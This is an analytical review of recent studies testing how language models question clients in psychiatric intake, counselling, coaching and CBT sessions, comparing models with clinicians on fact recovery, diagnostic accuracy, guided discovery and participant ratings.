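When a model interviews a real person, nobody has a full list of the facts it should uncover. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had language models interview 101 volunteers in Persian. Two psychologists then judged from the transcripts which diagnosis, if any, each interview supported. If a volunteer had once had a manic episode and the model never asked about it, the psychologists would have missed it too, and their agreement with the system's diagnosis would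 have looked like success. With a planted profile, researchers can detect this kind of omission.

The method depends on someone deciding which facts count and on the simulated client holding them back until asked. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated clients tend to report more symptoms than real people do, so recovery figures are probably too high for every interviewer.

### The Johns Hopkins pilot

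The pilot by Shi and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University is small, but it had clinicians and a model interview the same clients. The team wrote twelve client profiles and used three: one client with major depression and suicidal thoughts, one with generalized anxiety, and one with bipolar II disorder. Each profile contains a safety concern that should prompt further questions. Of the ten yes-or-no fields, four cover substance use, four cover work and home life, and two cover psychiatric history.

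Each client answers from a bank of about 200 memories. Ten hold the planted facts, and a language model wrote the other 190 in advance and filled them with everyday detail. When the interviewer sends a message, a program compares its meaning with every memory, using the same cosine similarity that Teferra and colleagues used to compare replies. The program adds a little random noise and passes the five closest memories to the model that writes the reply, so a question about drinking should bring up the memory about alcohol. The client plays down substance use when first asked. Over 16 interviews, the clients departed from their profiles on 2 of the 20 fields.

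The memory system comes from *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which compared its simulated participants with 450 people in interviews for qualitative research. That is good support for using the system to test research interviewers, but nobody has yet made the same comparison for psychiatric intake.

Of the 21 people who agreed to take part, 12 finished and seven met the criteria. The results exclude one of the seven, who was the only clinician to interview a particular client, leaving six clinicians and two clients. Each clinician typed for about 20 minutes, although intakes at Johns Hopkins routinely take more than an hour. GPT-4o interviewed each client five times. To keep the comparison fair, the team limited it to the average number of messages clinicians had sent that client, which was 26 for one and 29 for the other.

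| Outcome | Six clinician interviews | Ten GPT-4o interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts with the answer "yes" recovered | 7 of 18 (39%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Questions that open in yes-or-no form | 34% | 77% |
| Questions that invite elaboration | 27% | 41% |
| Safety concern identified | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Qualifying detail obtained, where identified | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

The two measures of openness gave opposite results because GPT-4o tended to ask two things at once. For example, it would ask whether the client had ever talked to a doctor about their anxiety or whether this was their first attempt to get help. The opening counts as yes-or-no, but the added half led the model judge to class the question as inviting elaboration, even though a client who replies "first time" has given only one fact.

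GPT-4o asked a question in every message, while 9% of clinicians' messages had no question. Some of the messages without questions worked well. When one clinician remarked that the client couldn't fight their way out of the numbness, the client disclosed more than they had in response to the previous question.

### Why precision and accuracy diverge

After each interview, somebody has to fill in the ten fields. The clinicians did this from memory, but for the main comparison GPT-4o filled in the form from the transcript for both groups, so differences in memory don't explain the gap. (The clinicians' own forms agreed with the transcript versions on 87.1% of fields.) Each field could be marked yes, no, or unclear. Shi and colleagues then computed two scores:

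precision = correct answers / fields answered yes or no

accuracy = correct answers / all fields

Precision is the share of answered fields that are correct, while accuracy also counts blank fields as errors. Accuracy therefore equals precision multiplied by the share of fields answered. An interviewer who answers one field correctly and leaves the other nine blank has 100% precision and 10% accuracy.

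| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fields to fill in | 60 | 100 |
| Answered yes or no | 30 | 78 |
| Correct | 30 | 74 |
| Precision | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 74% |
| Accuracy if every field were marked "no" | 70% | 75% |

The clinicians made no errors but left half the fields open. GPT-4o's interviews filled in far more fields, with four errors. On accuracy alone, the model appears clearly better.

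The last row of the table shows why that is misleading. Only 25 of the 100 fields in the GPT-4o interviews had the answer "yes", so marking every field "no" without an interview would have scored 75%, one point higher than GPT-4o and 25 points higher than the clinicians. Some of the recorded answers were guesses of this kind. When a topic never came up in the conversation, the form still had a definite answer in 21 of 37 cases for GPT-4o and 5 of 18 for the clinicians. All of these answers were "no", and nearly all were correct. Counting them as blanks would reduce accuracy to about 54% for GPT-4o and 42% for the clinicians, halving the gap.

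Recovery of the "yes" facts is a fairer measure because a guessed "no" earns no credit. GPT-4o leads here by 88% to 39%. However, the totals of 25 and 18 fit only if one client had four "yes" fields and the other had one, so the comparison covers only five facts about two invented people.

The choice of fields also favors an interviewer that works through a checklist. A paper form could collect most of the fields, and none covers when the problem began, how severe it is or what the client thinks caused it. A clinician who spent the 20 minutes on the client's depression and left tobacco for the next visit would score poorly, much like Counselor B in the invented example earlier.

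### What happened after a disclosure

GPT-4o nearly always asked about safety but rarely followed up. In one interview, it asked about thoughts of self-harm. The client partly denied having them but said they sometimes got tired of everything, and the model then asked about concentration.

Shi and colleagues read all ten runs for this pattern. In six, the client disclosed something and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it. In a seventh, the model acknowledged the disclosure first. In one run the model never raised safety, and in another it followed up on earlier episodes rather than the present risk. It pursued the present risk in only one run. When a client gave a clinician a similar half-denial, the clinician stayed on the subject for six turns in a row and asked again directly when the client said it was hard to explain.

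This is the most useful finding in the pilot, and a recovery score would not show it. The model asks constantly but still failed at proactive questioning here, because the right next question depended on the answer it had just received.

But the counts are too small to establish a difference between the groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = .12 for identifying the concern and p = .52 for obtaining detail. If one of the two clinicians who obtained detail had not done so, the clinicians' rate would have equaled the model's. Every client had a safety concern, so the pilot also couldn't show whether an interviewer would report one where none existed.

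Johns Hopkins offers GPT-4o to staff in a secure system approved for health information, so it is a realistic choice for a hospital. However, it dates from May 2024, which makes it a poor guide to current models.

### Choosing from 655 questions

Four members of the same group had already studied question choice on its own. *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery* (Gui, Zandi and colleagues, 2026) uses 655 of the intake questions that clinicians at a large psychiatry department had written. In each interview, a simulated client answered up to 20 questions from this bank, and a model judge checked the transcript for ten yes-or-no facts.

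The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next question. The first drew questions at random. The second followed a fixed form, which covered topics in an order based on published clinical guidance, with safety early. In the third, a program drew 40 unused questions at random for each turn, and GPT-4o picked the one most likely to produce new information. The researchers ran each method five times with every combination of four clients and five styles of behavior, for 100 interviews per method.

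| Method | Accuracy, all clients | Accuracy, guarded clients who answer briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 51.7% | 26.5% |
| Fixed form | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o chooses | 95.4% | 89.0% |

Precision was above 98% for all three methods, so nearly all the difference came from whether the interview reached the right topics in time. A good fixed form scored 33 points higher than random questions, and letting the model adapt added another 11. With talkative or forthcoming clients, the form did almost as well as the model.

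Adapting helped mainly with clients who were both guarded and brief. The form covers each topic once, whereas the model can ask another question on the same topic if the client deflects. Gui and colleagues designed their guarded clients to deflect at first and answer on follow-up, so the benchmark rewards persistence. Some real clients would stay silent or resent being asked again.

GPT-4o also had the advantage of instructions that listed, at every turn, the target facts it had not yet recovered. The fixed form had no such list, and neither does a clinician meeting a new patient. The 95.4% therefore shows that the model can match questions to known gaps, which is easier than working out what the gaps are. A hospital that already knows which ten facts it wants to collect could still find that ability useful.

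This comparison included no clinicians. GPT-4o models played the client, chose the questions and judged the transcripts. The questions were all prewritten because clinicians who advised the team feared that a model writing its own might ask something unsafe or misleading.

### Whether a model notices that it should ask

An interviewer has to recognize that it doesn't know enough before it can choose a good question. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, tested this with Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms, followed by psychiatric history, examinations and related medical conditions. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which they could make a diagnosis, or judged the whole note insufficient.

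A model sees the first section of a case and responds. If it diagnoses, the case ends. If it asks for more information, it gets the next section and responds again. Once no sections remain, it should either diagnose or decline to.

When the prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, most models rarely sought more information at the first stage, even in cases where the psychiatrists needed it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 asked for more in over half of these cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than those made on time.

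Premature diagnoses are partly a result of prompts that ask for a diagnosis. When the prompt explicitly allowed the models to decline, they made fewer premature diagnoses but also failed to diagnose many clients whose notes contained enough information. Even with this permission and complete notes, most models diagnosed over 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral was more cautious, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with sufficient information. Presacan and colleagues conclude that prompting replaces one kind of error with another rather than removing errors. Their estimates for insufficient cases are less stable than the rest because only about 9% of the notes fell into that group.

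Safe-Psych measures whether a model decides to ask a question, but not how good the question is. The model receives the next section of the note whatever it asks, so a vague request for more details scores the same as a precise question about past manic episodes.

*Move by Move* found that current models asked more questions than clinicians did. Compared with that finding, these results suggest that how much a model asks depends heavily on the task. The same general-purpose models may ask many questions when told to act as a therapist but settle on an answer early when asked to diagnose a written case.

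### Interviews that follow a diagnostic tree

One way to reduce premature diagnosis is to tell the model what it has to rule out. *ProAI* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) builds a diagnostic interviewer on the decision trees of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Each point in a tree is a criterion, such as whether the client's low mood follows substance use. One agent, a model with a defined role, reads the latest answer and decides whether the client meets the criterion, fails to meet it, has contradicted an earlier answer, or needs another question. It then moves along the tree, stays at the same criterion or goes back. A second agent phrases the next question.

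The researchers tested ProAI on simulated clients drawn from 113 cases of depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety. They measured the share of key criteria checked during the interview and the share of correct diagnoses. The table shows GPT-4o's results. In the version with retrieved text, the model could look up diagnostic material but had no tree to follow.

| Disorder group | Key criteria checked, retrieved text | Key criteria checked, tree | Correct, plain prompt | Correct, retrieved text | Correct, tree |
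|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 24% | 98% | 26% | 25% | 83% |
| Bipolar | 74% | 77% | 29% | 40% | 73% |
| Anxiety | 29% | 94% | 40% | 48% | 80% |

For depression and anxiety, the tree made the interviews far more thorough, and the diagnoses improved too. For bipolar disorder, the versions with and without the tree checked almost the same share of criteria, but the version with the tree made nearly twice as many correct diagnoses. The tree must therefore also have helped the model interpret the answers.

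The measure of thoroughness probably favors ProAI, because the key criteria are points on the kind of tree it follows. The simulated clients came from only three groups of disorders, and the system needs a hand-built tree for each new area. If a client's problem lies outside the trees, ProAI might interview them systematically about the wrong problem.

Ten people played assigned clients and rated the systems. For the depression cases, ProAI scored 0.65 on empathy, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. These ratings suggest that ProAI's tree did not make the interview feel like an interrogation. But the raters were acting a part, so their ratings are weak evidence of how someone in distress would feel.

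### Newer models and clients who reveal only what is asked

Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, tested more recent models under tighter control. They created 345 simulated clients covering 23 disorders. For each question, one step identifies which hidden fact the question is about, and a second step gives only that fact to the model that writes the reply, so the client can't give away the diagnosis by accident. If the question matches nothing in the profile, the client expresses uncertainty or says that the problem is absent.

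The interviewer could ask questions for up to 20 turns and stop whenever it was ready to diagnose. Shin and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 1 on whether it helped separate the diagnoses still under consideration or covered a required criterion, with questions about settled matters scoring 0. Shin and colleagues also measured how much of the evidence required for its chosen diagnosis the interviewer had collected. The results below are with GPT 5.6 Terra as both the client and the judge.

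| Interviewer | Question targeting | Average turns | Required evidence collected | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 69% | 75.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.43 | 15.1 | 73% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.55 | 7.3 | 67% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.32 | 11.5 | 58% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 19.4 | 63% | 41.5% |

Llama used nearly all its turns and would have ranked first by number of questions, but it had the fewest correct diagnoses. GPT 5.4 took twice as many turns as Gemini and collected slightly more evidence, but their diagnosis scores were within three points of each other.

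These figures also depend on the model playing the client. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the client and judge, GPT 5.4 needed 10.6 turns instead of 15.1, but its accuracy fell by about four points.

Two psychiatrists rated 351 of the questions, and their ratings correlated with the targeting score at r = 0.46. The score therefore captures some of what clinicians recognize as good questioning, but it leaves most of the variation in their ratings unexplained. The design may also undervalue open questions. Since each question is matched to a single hidden fact, "Tell me what the last few weeks have been like" can bring out one fact at most and may bring out none. In the interviews Roter and Hall recorded, open questions predicted disclosure better than closed ones.

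DIPSY doesn't score empathy or risk assessment, so it can't show whether these newer models would follow up on a disclosure better than GPT-4o did at Johns Hopkins.

### Poor asking or poor reasoning

A wrong diagnosis can come from missing facts or from faulty reasoning about known facts. To tell these apart, researchers can run each case twice. In the first run, the model conducts the interview, and in the second, it receives the full case instead. If the model does well only in the second run, its problem lies in the interview.

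The clearest published figures come from dentistry. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned 118 real case reports into simulated patients. Each model questioned the patient until it was confident of the diagnosis, then wrote a treatment plan. As a control, the researchers gave the models the patient's entire case description. GPT-4.1 graded the results against criteria agreed on by experts, with a maximum score of 1.

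| Model | Model asks the questions | Model receives the full case | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.503 | 0.747 | 0.244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.494 | 0.706 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.387 | 0.662 | 0.274 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.351 | 0.692 | 0.342 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.306 | 0.602 | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.222 | 0.581 | 0.359 |

Every model gained, and the gains were larger than chance would explain. The order changed as well. Gemini was ahead of Claude when each had to question the patient, and behind it when both had the facts. A test with only one of the two conditions would have missed this. (MedGPT comes from Medlinker, a company that employs several members of the research team.)

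Ma and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is gathering information, not clinical reasoning. The models do score much lower when they have to interview, but the conclusion is too strong. For every model except Claude, having the full case raised the score by less than the remaining gap to a perfect score. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 0.212 and still fell 0.294 short. A perfect score may be unrealistic, but these models also had considerable difficulty when they had all the information.

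The control doesn't isolate questioning completely either, because a model that interviews a patient can also lose track of the answers or stop too soon. DeepSeek and Baichuan-M2 had notably short conversations. Looking up clinical guidelines at each turn, which should help with missing knowledge, added only about 0.04 to the interview scores of the two best models.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), a larger study outside psychiatry, found an effect in the same direction. It built simulated encounters from 1,000 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with one sentence about the patient and can question the patient or request tests, up to 50 times. Every model diagnosed less accurately this way than when given the complete case. Once the right questions had been asked, weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest.

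The full-case condition can make models look better than they are, because whoever wrote up the case usually already knew the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared different versions of the same 1,053 cases and found that models diagnosed far more easily from benchmark summaries than from what was known when the patient arrived. The wording of the summaries gave clues even after diagnostic terms were removed. Some of the gain in the dental study may therefore come from clues in the write-up that no patient could have given in answer to a question. Hindsight raised scores more than it changed the ranking of models, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the size of the gain from seeing the full case.

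Mohammadi and colleagues used 53 simulated clients instead of written cases and paired each of two interviewers with each of two diagnosers. One interviewer had only basic instructions. The other also had a private notepad, 60 short guides written by experts, and diagnostic reference material. Each diagnoser read the transcripts from both interviewers, so any difference in a diagnoser's accuracy between the two sets had to come from the interviews.

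With GPT-5.6 Terra, the better-equipped interviewer raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 73.6% to 83.0% when the basic diagnoser read the transcripts. Improving only the diagnoser raised it to 75.5%. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the better interviewer added 2 percentage points and the better diagnoser added 9. Whether asking or reasoning limits accuracy more seems to depend on the model, though with 53 clients a gain of 9 points is five cases.

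Two psychologists also rated 46 of the Terra transcripts without knowing which interviewer had produced them. They gave the better-equipped interviewer higher marks for rapport and flow, but about the same marks for diagnostic inquiry.

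## Full sessions rated by clinicians and participants

Counting recovered facts doesn't measure whether the client felt understood or wanted to keep talking, so researchers ask clients, or clinicians who read the transcripts, to rate whole sessions. What the ratings can show depends heavily on the client, who may be a volunteer with a real worry, someone playing a patient, or a past client whose lines the researchers reuse.

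### How PsyProbe decides what to ask

*PsyProbe* offers the most direct test of proactive questioning with people who brought their own concerns. The system, from Seoul National University, keeps a running case formulation (a clinician's working account of what the problem is, where it came from and what keeps it going). It sorts what the client says into six slots, five of which come from the "Five Ps", a framework for case formulation. The developers added the sixth, impact, because diagnostic standards treat trouble functioning in daily life as a core sign of disorder.

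| Slot | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting | The complaint as the client describes it | Cancels on friends at the last minute |
| Precipitating | Recent events that set it off | An argument at a birthday dinner |
| Perpetuating | What keeps it going | Feels relieved after each cancellation |
| Predisposing | Long-standing vulnerabilities | Changed schools often as a child |
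| Protective | Strengths and support | Calls a sister every week |
| Impact | Effects on daily life | Sleeps badly before any social event |

When a message arrives, the system looks for wording that suggests distorted thinking, such as "always" or "my fault", and then fills whatever slots the client's own words support. A later step may add a reasonable inference, but it has to mark it as one. The system then scores how incomplete each slot is:

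gap = 0.40 × missing + 0.45 × weak evidence + 0.20 × weak provenance + 0.15 × not updated this turn

Each term is 1 if it applies and 0 if not, and the total can't exceed 1. Evidence is weak when no passage from the client backs the entry or when confidence in it is low. Provenance is weak when the entry lacks strong supporting signals. The developers set the weights after running pilot sessions and getting advice from a certified counselor.

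If the client in the table said a few messages ago that the trouble began with the argument, that slot scores 0.15 because only the last term applies. If the system has also guessed that relief keeps the habit going, but has no client statement to quote in support, that slot scores 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80. The next question is therefore more likely to be about what happens around a cancellation than about the argument.

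The formula is less useful early in a session because empty slots normally have weak evidence and weak provenance too, which pushes their scores past the cap and leaves them tied at 1. The formula also ignores how much a gap matters. No slot covers the risk of suicide or self-harm, so not knowing about it doesn't raise any score.

A language model then uses the recent conversation to draft candidate questions for the slots with the largest gaps. It mostly holds back questions about strengths and support, since these tend to move the conversation toward solutions too early. Meanwhile, another module chooses two kinds of reply, such as a reflection and an open question, and the system drafts two or three sentences that combine them.

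Finally, a critic (another call to the language model) reviews the draft. It checks whether the reply needs a question, whether the question fits what the client has just said, and whether it repeats a recent one. The critic can keep the question, replace it with another candidate, remove it, or add one where the draft has none. If it could only add missing questions, the system would ask a question at every turn, as GPT-4o did in the Johns Hopkins interviews.

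### The PsyProbe trial

The 27 participants were Korean students or employed professionals with an average age of 29.8, and two thirds used language models daily. Each wrote down personal concerns, then discussed the same topic in three sessions of up to 20 minutes, held in random order. One session was with GPT-4o, one with PsyProbe (which also ran on GPT-4o) and one with a certified counselor. Participants rated each session, and the counselor rated the two systems.

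| Measure | GPT-4o | PsyProbe | Counselor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question rate | 0.263 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| Core issue understanding, 1 to 5 (counselor's rating) | 1.153 | 3.370 | – |
| Quality of probing questions, 0 to 2 (counselor's rating) | 0.951 | 1.440 | – |
| Willingness to continue, 0 to 2 (participants) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Naturalness, 1 to 5 (participants) | 2.87 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
| Empathy, 1 to 5 (participants) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |

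PsyProbe asked questions about as often as the counselor and three times as often as plain GPT-4o. The question rate is meant to be a share of utterances, but 0.8 probably means that about four turns in five contained a question. The published replies run to two or three sentences with a single question at the end, so a count by sentence could not reach 0.8. The rate is also far above the 27.4% inquiry rate of the clinicians in *Move by Move*, who were mostly past the exploring stage and spoke instead of typing. PsyProbe matched one counselor in short exploratory chats, and a different counselor might have asked questions at a different rate.

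Participants were much more willing to continue with PsyProbe than with GPT-4o. Some said that GPT-4o seemed to wrap up the conversation early and left them few openings to say more. On both willingness to continue and naturalness, PsyProbe's score was about two thirds of the way from GPT-4o's to the counselor's.

On empathy, PsyProbe closed about a tenth of the gap with the counselor. The developers suspect that their simple rules for reflecting limited it, because the counselor reflected in more varied ways and could keep a conversation going by reflection alone. PsyProbe asked questions as often as the counselor, but participants found it less empathic and less worth continuing with, so the number of questions can't explain the counselor's higher ratings.

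It is unclear how much of the gain came from PsyProbe's six slots and critic. The prompt for GPT-4o followed the psychologist Carl Rogers' principles of client-centered counseling, which stress empathy, genuineness and acceptance, and limited replies to four sentences, so it gave the model little reason to probe. Chiu and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-4's rate of questions about experiences by adding one sentence to its prompt, so the trial should also have compared PsyProbe with GPT-4o instructed to ask more questions. It shows that PsyProbe beats a reactive prompt, but not that it beats a short prompt with that instruction.

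The counselor who rated the two systems had also run the human sessions. Having talked with each participant about the same topic, the counselor had some basis for judging what the core issue was. But this also made the counselor's own view of the problem the standard, and a system that asked similar questions would be more likely to reach that view. With only one rater, agreement between raters could not be measured. The difference between 1.153, almost the lowest possible score, and 3.370 is too large to attribute to the rater's taste alone, but a second clinician might well have found a smaller one.

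Text-similarity scores reflected little of this and, taken alone, would suggest that PsyProbe added almost nothing. The developers generated a reply from each system to every client message in the human sessions and compared it with the counselor's reply. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, was 0.213 for GPT-4o and 0.228 for PsyProbe. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, was 0.543 for GPT-4o and 0.554 for PsyProbe.

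The system's separate parts were tested only with these same scores. Removing the question-drafting module and the critic lowered ROUGE-1 slightly, from 0.2277 to 0.222. Removing the module that chooses the kind of reply left it almost unchanged, at 0.2280. Participants never tried the versions with parts removed, so the trial can't show which part made people want to keep talking.

### When questions wear people out

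*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of health coaching, found that people can quickly tire of questions. It tested five coaches built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 31 people, who each talked with all five in random order. Participants spoke as themselves. They picked the scenario closest to their own situation from a list of 33 about sleep, fitness, habits and everyday problems, and opened all five conversations with the same line.

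One coach was directive and gave advice freely, as Gemini does by default. The other four each combined one of two sets of instructions with one of two kinds of control over the conversation. The "base" instructions called for proactive questions without specifying what to ask about. The "expert" instructions, drawn from interviews with 11 professional coaches, covered the client's purpose, then constraints, preferences and barriers, before any recommendation. Under interrogative control, the program decided at each turn whether to probe further or make a recommendation. Under facilitative control, it decided whether to make a recommendation or end the conversation.

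| Coach | Ranked first or second of five | Conversations without a natural ending |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, facilitative | 61.3% | 16–19% |
| Base, facilitative | 58.1% | 16–19% |
| Directive | 41.9% | 25.8% |
| Base, interrogative | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Expert, interrogative | 3.2% | 71.0% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the rankings of the two interrogative coaches, but its other results fit the order shown here.)

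The expert interrogative coach had the professionals' own list of topics to ask about, but it finished in the top two for one participant in 31. By chance, a coach would do so 40% of the time. One participant complained that a coach had asked a lot of open questions and then made a suggestion at the end, which made the conversation feel one-sided. Another had to bring the coach back to the original topic.

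Participants were also less satisfied with coaches that explored the motivation behind their goal, after controlling for the other ratings. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the expert coaches asked most about motivation and that one of them was the least popular of all, which alone could explain this result. Some participants liked those questions, though. One praised a coach for addressing the work stress that caused their trouble sleeping, not just the waking at night.

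These findings seem to contradict the PsyProbe trial, where the system that asked more kept people talking, but the participants wanted different things. Those in the coaching study had a practical problem and expected a recommendation, while PsyProbe's had agreed to a counseling session about a personal worry. PsyProbe also paired most of its questions with a reflection and used a critic to catch repeats. It was compared with a prompt that closed conversations down, whereas the interrogative coaches were compared with facilitative ones that both asked and advised. Srinivas and colleagues didn't report how often each coach asked questions, so the studies can't be compared by question rate.

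The coaching study also tested whether outsiders would judge a session as the client did. Three of the professional coaches rated all 155 transcripts on the same questions the participants had answered. Their agreement with participants (an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.5 for usability, alliance and goal setting, but only 0.25 for the motivational interviewing items. Experts reading a transcript may miss much of how a question felt to the participant.

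### Guided discovery in CBT sessions

In CBT, the skill closest to proactive questioning is guided discovery, in which the counselor uses questions to help clients reach their own conclusions. It is one of 11 items on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Raters score each item from 0 to 6, and a total of 40 out of 66 is the conventional threshold for competence.

Three studies used the scale. In one, *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5* (Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues, 2025), a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text session with a person playing the same patient. Of the 208 mental health professionals and trainees invited to rate the two transcripts, 75 finished. According to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), the raters did not know that one therapist was an AI, though some remarked that it sounded like one.

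On guided discovery, 24% of the raters scored the psychiatrist highly and 12% scored ChatGPT highly. The gap was wider for eliciting feedback, at 29% for the psychiatrist and 9% for ChatGPT. Raters were also more likely to say that ChatGPT asked too few questions or didn't follow up. The abstract describes the two as similar in understanding the patient's inner reality, despite scores of 36% for the psychiatrist and 19% for ChatGPT, because the p value of .004 did not meet the strict significance threshold of .001.

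Seventy-five people judged only two sessions, one by a psychiatrist and one by ChatGPT-3.5. Their agreement shows that these two transcripts differed in quality, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with another patient or therapist. ChatGPT-3.5 was also long out of date when the paper appeared.

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) compared far more sessions and used a better-prepared model. Over 18 months, seven volunteer counselors on a peer support site refined a CBT prompt for language models. They tested it in 110 sessions about problems from their own lives and discussed the results in 60 weekly meetings. When they noticed that the model had not asked about something, such as the user's values, they added an instruction to ask about it.

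The researchers took 27 real text sessions that clients of the site had agreed to make public. They gave GPT-4 the final prompt and the clients' lines, and recorded its replies in place of the human counselor's. Three licensed psychologists then read both versions of each session without knowing which was which.

The psychologists found that the peer counselors used skillful questions to help people examine their own thinking, while the model tended to lecture. One psychologist wrote that the model had "imposed a solution without asking the client for initial ideas". In one session, a client mentioned panic attacks, a child and cultural expectations at different points. The peer counselor asked whether the child was a recent arrival, learned that the client had just become a father, and connected this with the panic. The model had the same remarks but didn't ask about the child.

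The peer counselors had faults as well. They drifted off topic and sometimes set no agenda, and one paused a session to feed a neighbor's dog. The model was better organized and kept closer to the CBT method. Neither handled risk well. The model abruptly ended sessions when a client mentioned depression or self-harm, while the peer counselors carried on without referring the client to a professional. Both missed indirect signs of serious trouble, such as a client's remark about having nothing other than drugs.

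The reused client lines put the model at a disadvantage on guided discovery. As in other fixed-history tests, a question that the human hadn't asked got no answer. If the model didn't probe where the human had, the researchers left out the client's next line, so the model's session contained less of what the client had said. A live client might also have objected to a lecture, which would have given the model a chance to change course. Clients who allow their sessions to be published have probably had good ones, which further favors the humans. For these reasons, Iftikhar and colleagues chose not to analyze the rating-scale scores. The psychologists' comments are still useful evidence of missed questions, because the model's failure to ask about the new baby doesn't depend on what the client would have said next.

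In the third study, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one CBT session with a chatbot about their own problems. A news report on the study, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), describes the participants as university students with problems such as presentation anxiety and perfectionism. They exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot in 30 minutes, while a second model tracked the time and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next phase.

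Trained graduate students scored the transcripts, and the chatbot reached the 40-point mark in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, against 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. The difference was small but statistically significant (d = −0.30), and it disappeared when the team counted only the six high-quality studies of human therapists. The chatbot did better than the humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on specific ones, including finding the client's key beliefs and guiding the client to discoveries.

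Those raters knew the therapist was a chatbot, and the human scores came from other studies with other clients, so the totals are only roughly comparable. The pattern across skills is more informative because it matches the other two studies. ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and this locally hosted model all had trouble with guided discovery, whether the client was played by an actor, taken from a transcript or a student attending in person. None of the three is among today's leading models.

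### What outcome trials leave out

Good ratings for questioning matter most if the questions help clients get better. No published trial appears to report both how often or how well a therapy chatbot asked questions and how its clients' symptoms changed.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to Therabot or a waiting list, and measured symptoms and user experience. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced significant improvements and trust comparable to that in a human professional. According to Iftikhar and colleagues, clinicians reviewed all the messages Therabot sent, so the messages needed to code its questions exist.

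In a narrative review of chatbot therapy, Herbener observes that several randomized trials have shown promising effects but did little to examine therapeutic process. A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found that chatbots that generate text lowered depression scores by about as much as those that pick from stored replies (d = −0.27 and −0.25). This comparison does not show whether either kind asked its users questions.

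*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a randomized trial that came close to comparing two styles of conversation. Participants spent three weeks with either ChatGPT or a chatbot based on solution-focused brief therapy, which relies heavily on questions about past successes and hoped-for changes. Depressive symptoms fell in both groups compared with a group that received no intervention. The study doesn't establish which design features mattered, so the result is not evidence for or against asking questions.

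*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, did analyze what its chatbots wrote. It compared GPT-4 with a version set up as a supportive listener, and measured pronoun use, positive and negative tone, and emotion words in the chats. The supportive listener used "we" less often than GPT-4 did, but the women wrote in much the same way to both. The analysis did not count questions.

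Two studies without control groups are more informative about questioning. Socrates 2.0, from Rush University Medical Center, almost exclusively asks questions. A GPT-4o "therapist" leads the user through a Socratic dialogue about a belief, while two hidden models suggest improvements and track whether the belief is changing. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) gave 61 adults free access for four weeks, and participants used it about seven times on average.

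Symptoms of depression, social anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder all fell a little, with effect sizes between 0.25 and 0.33. Most participants had mild symptoms at the start, and the study had no control group, so some of the drop may be ordinary fluctuation. Many participants said the questions made them see problems differently, and one had learned to ask them without the tool. The main complaint was repetition. One user said "it kept asking me questions on my questions". An earlier version with no supervising models would sometimes ask for evidence that the user had just given. Held and colleagues did not code the questions, so it is unknown whether users who were asked better questions improved more.

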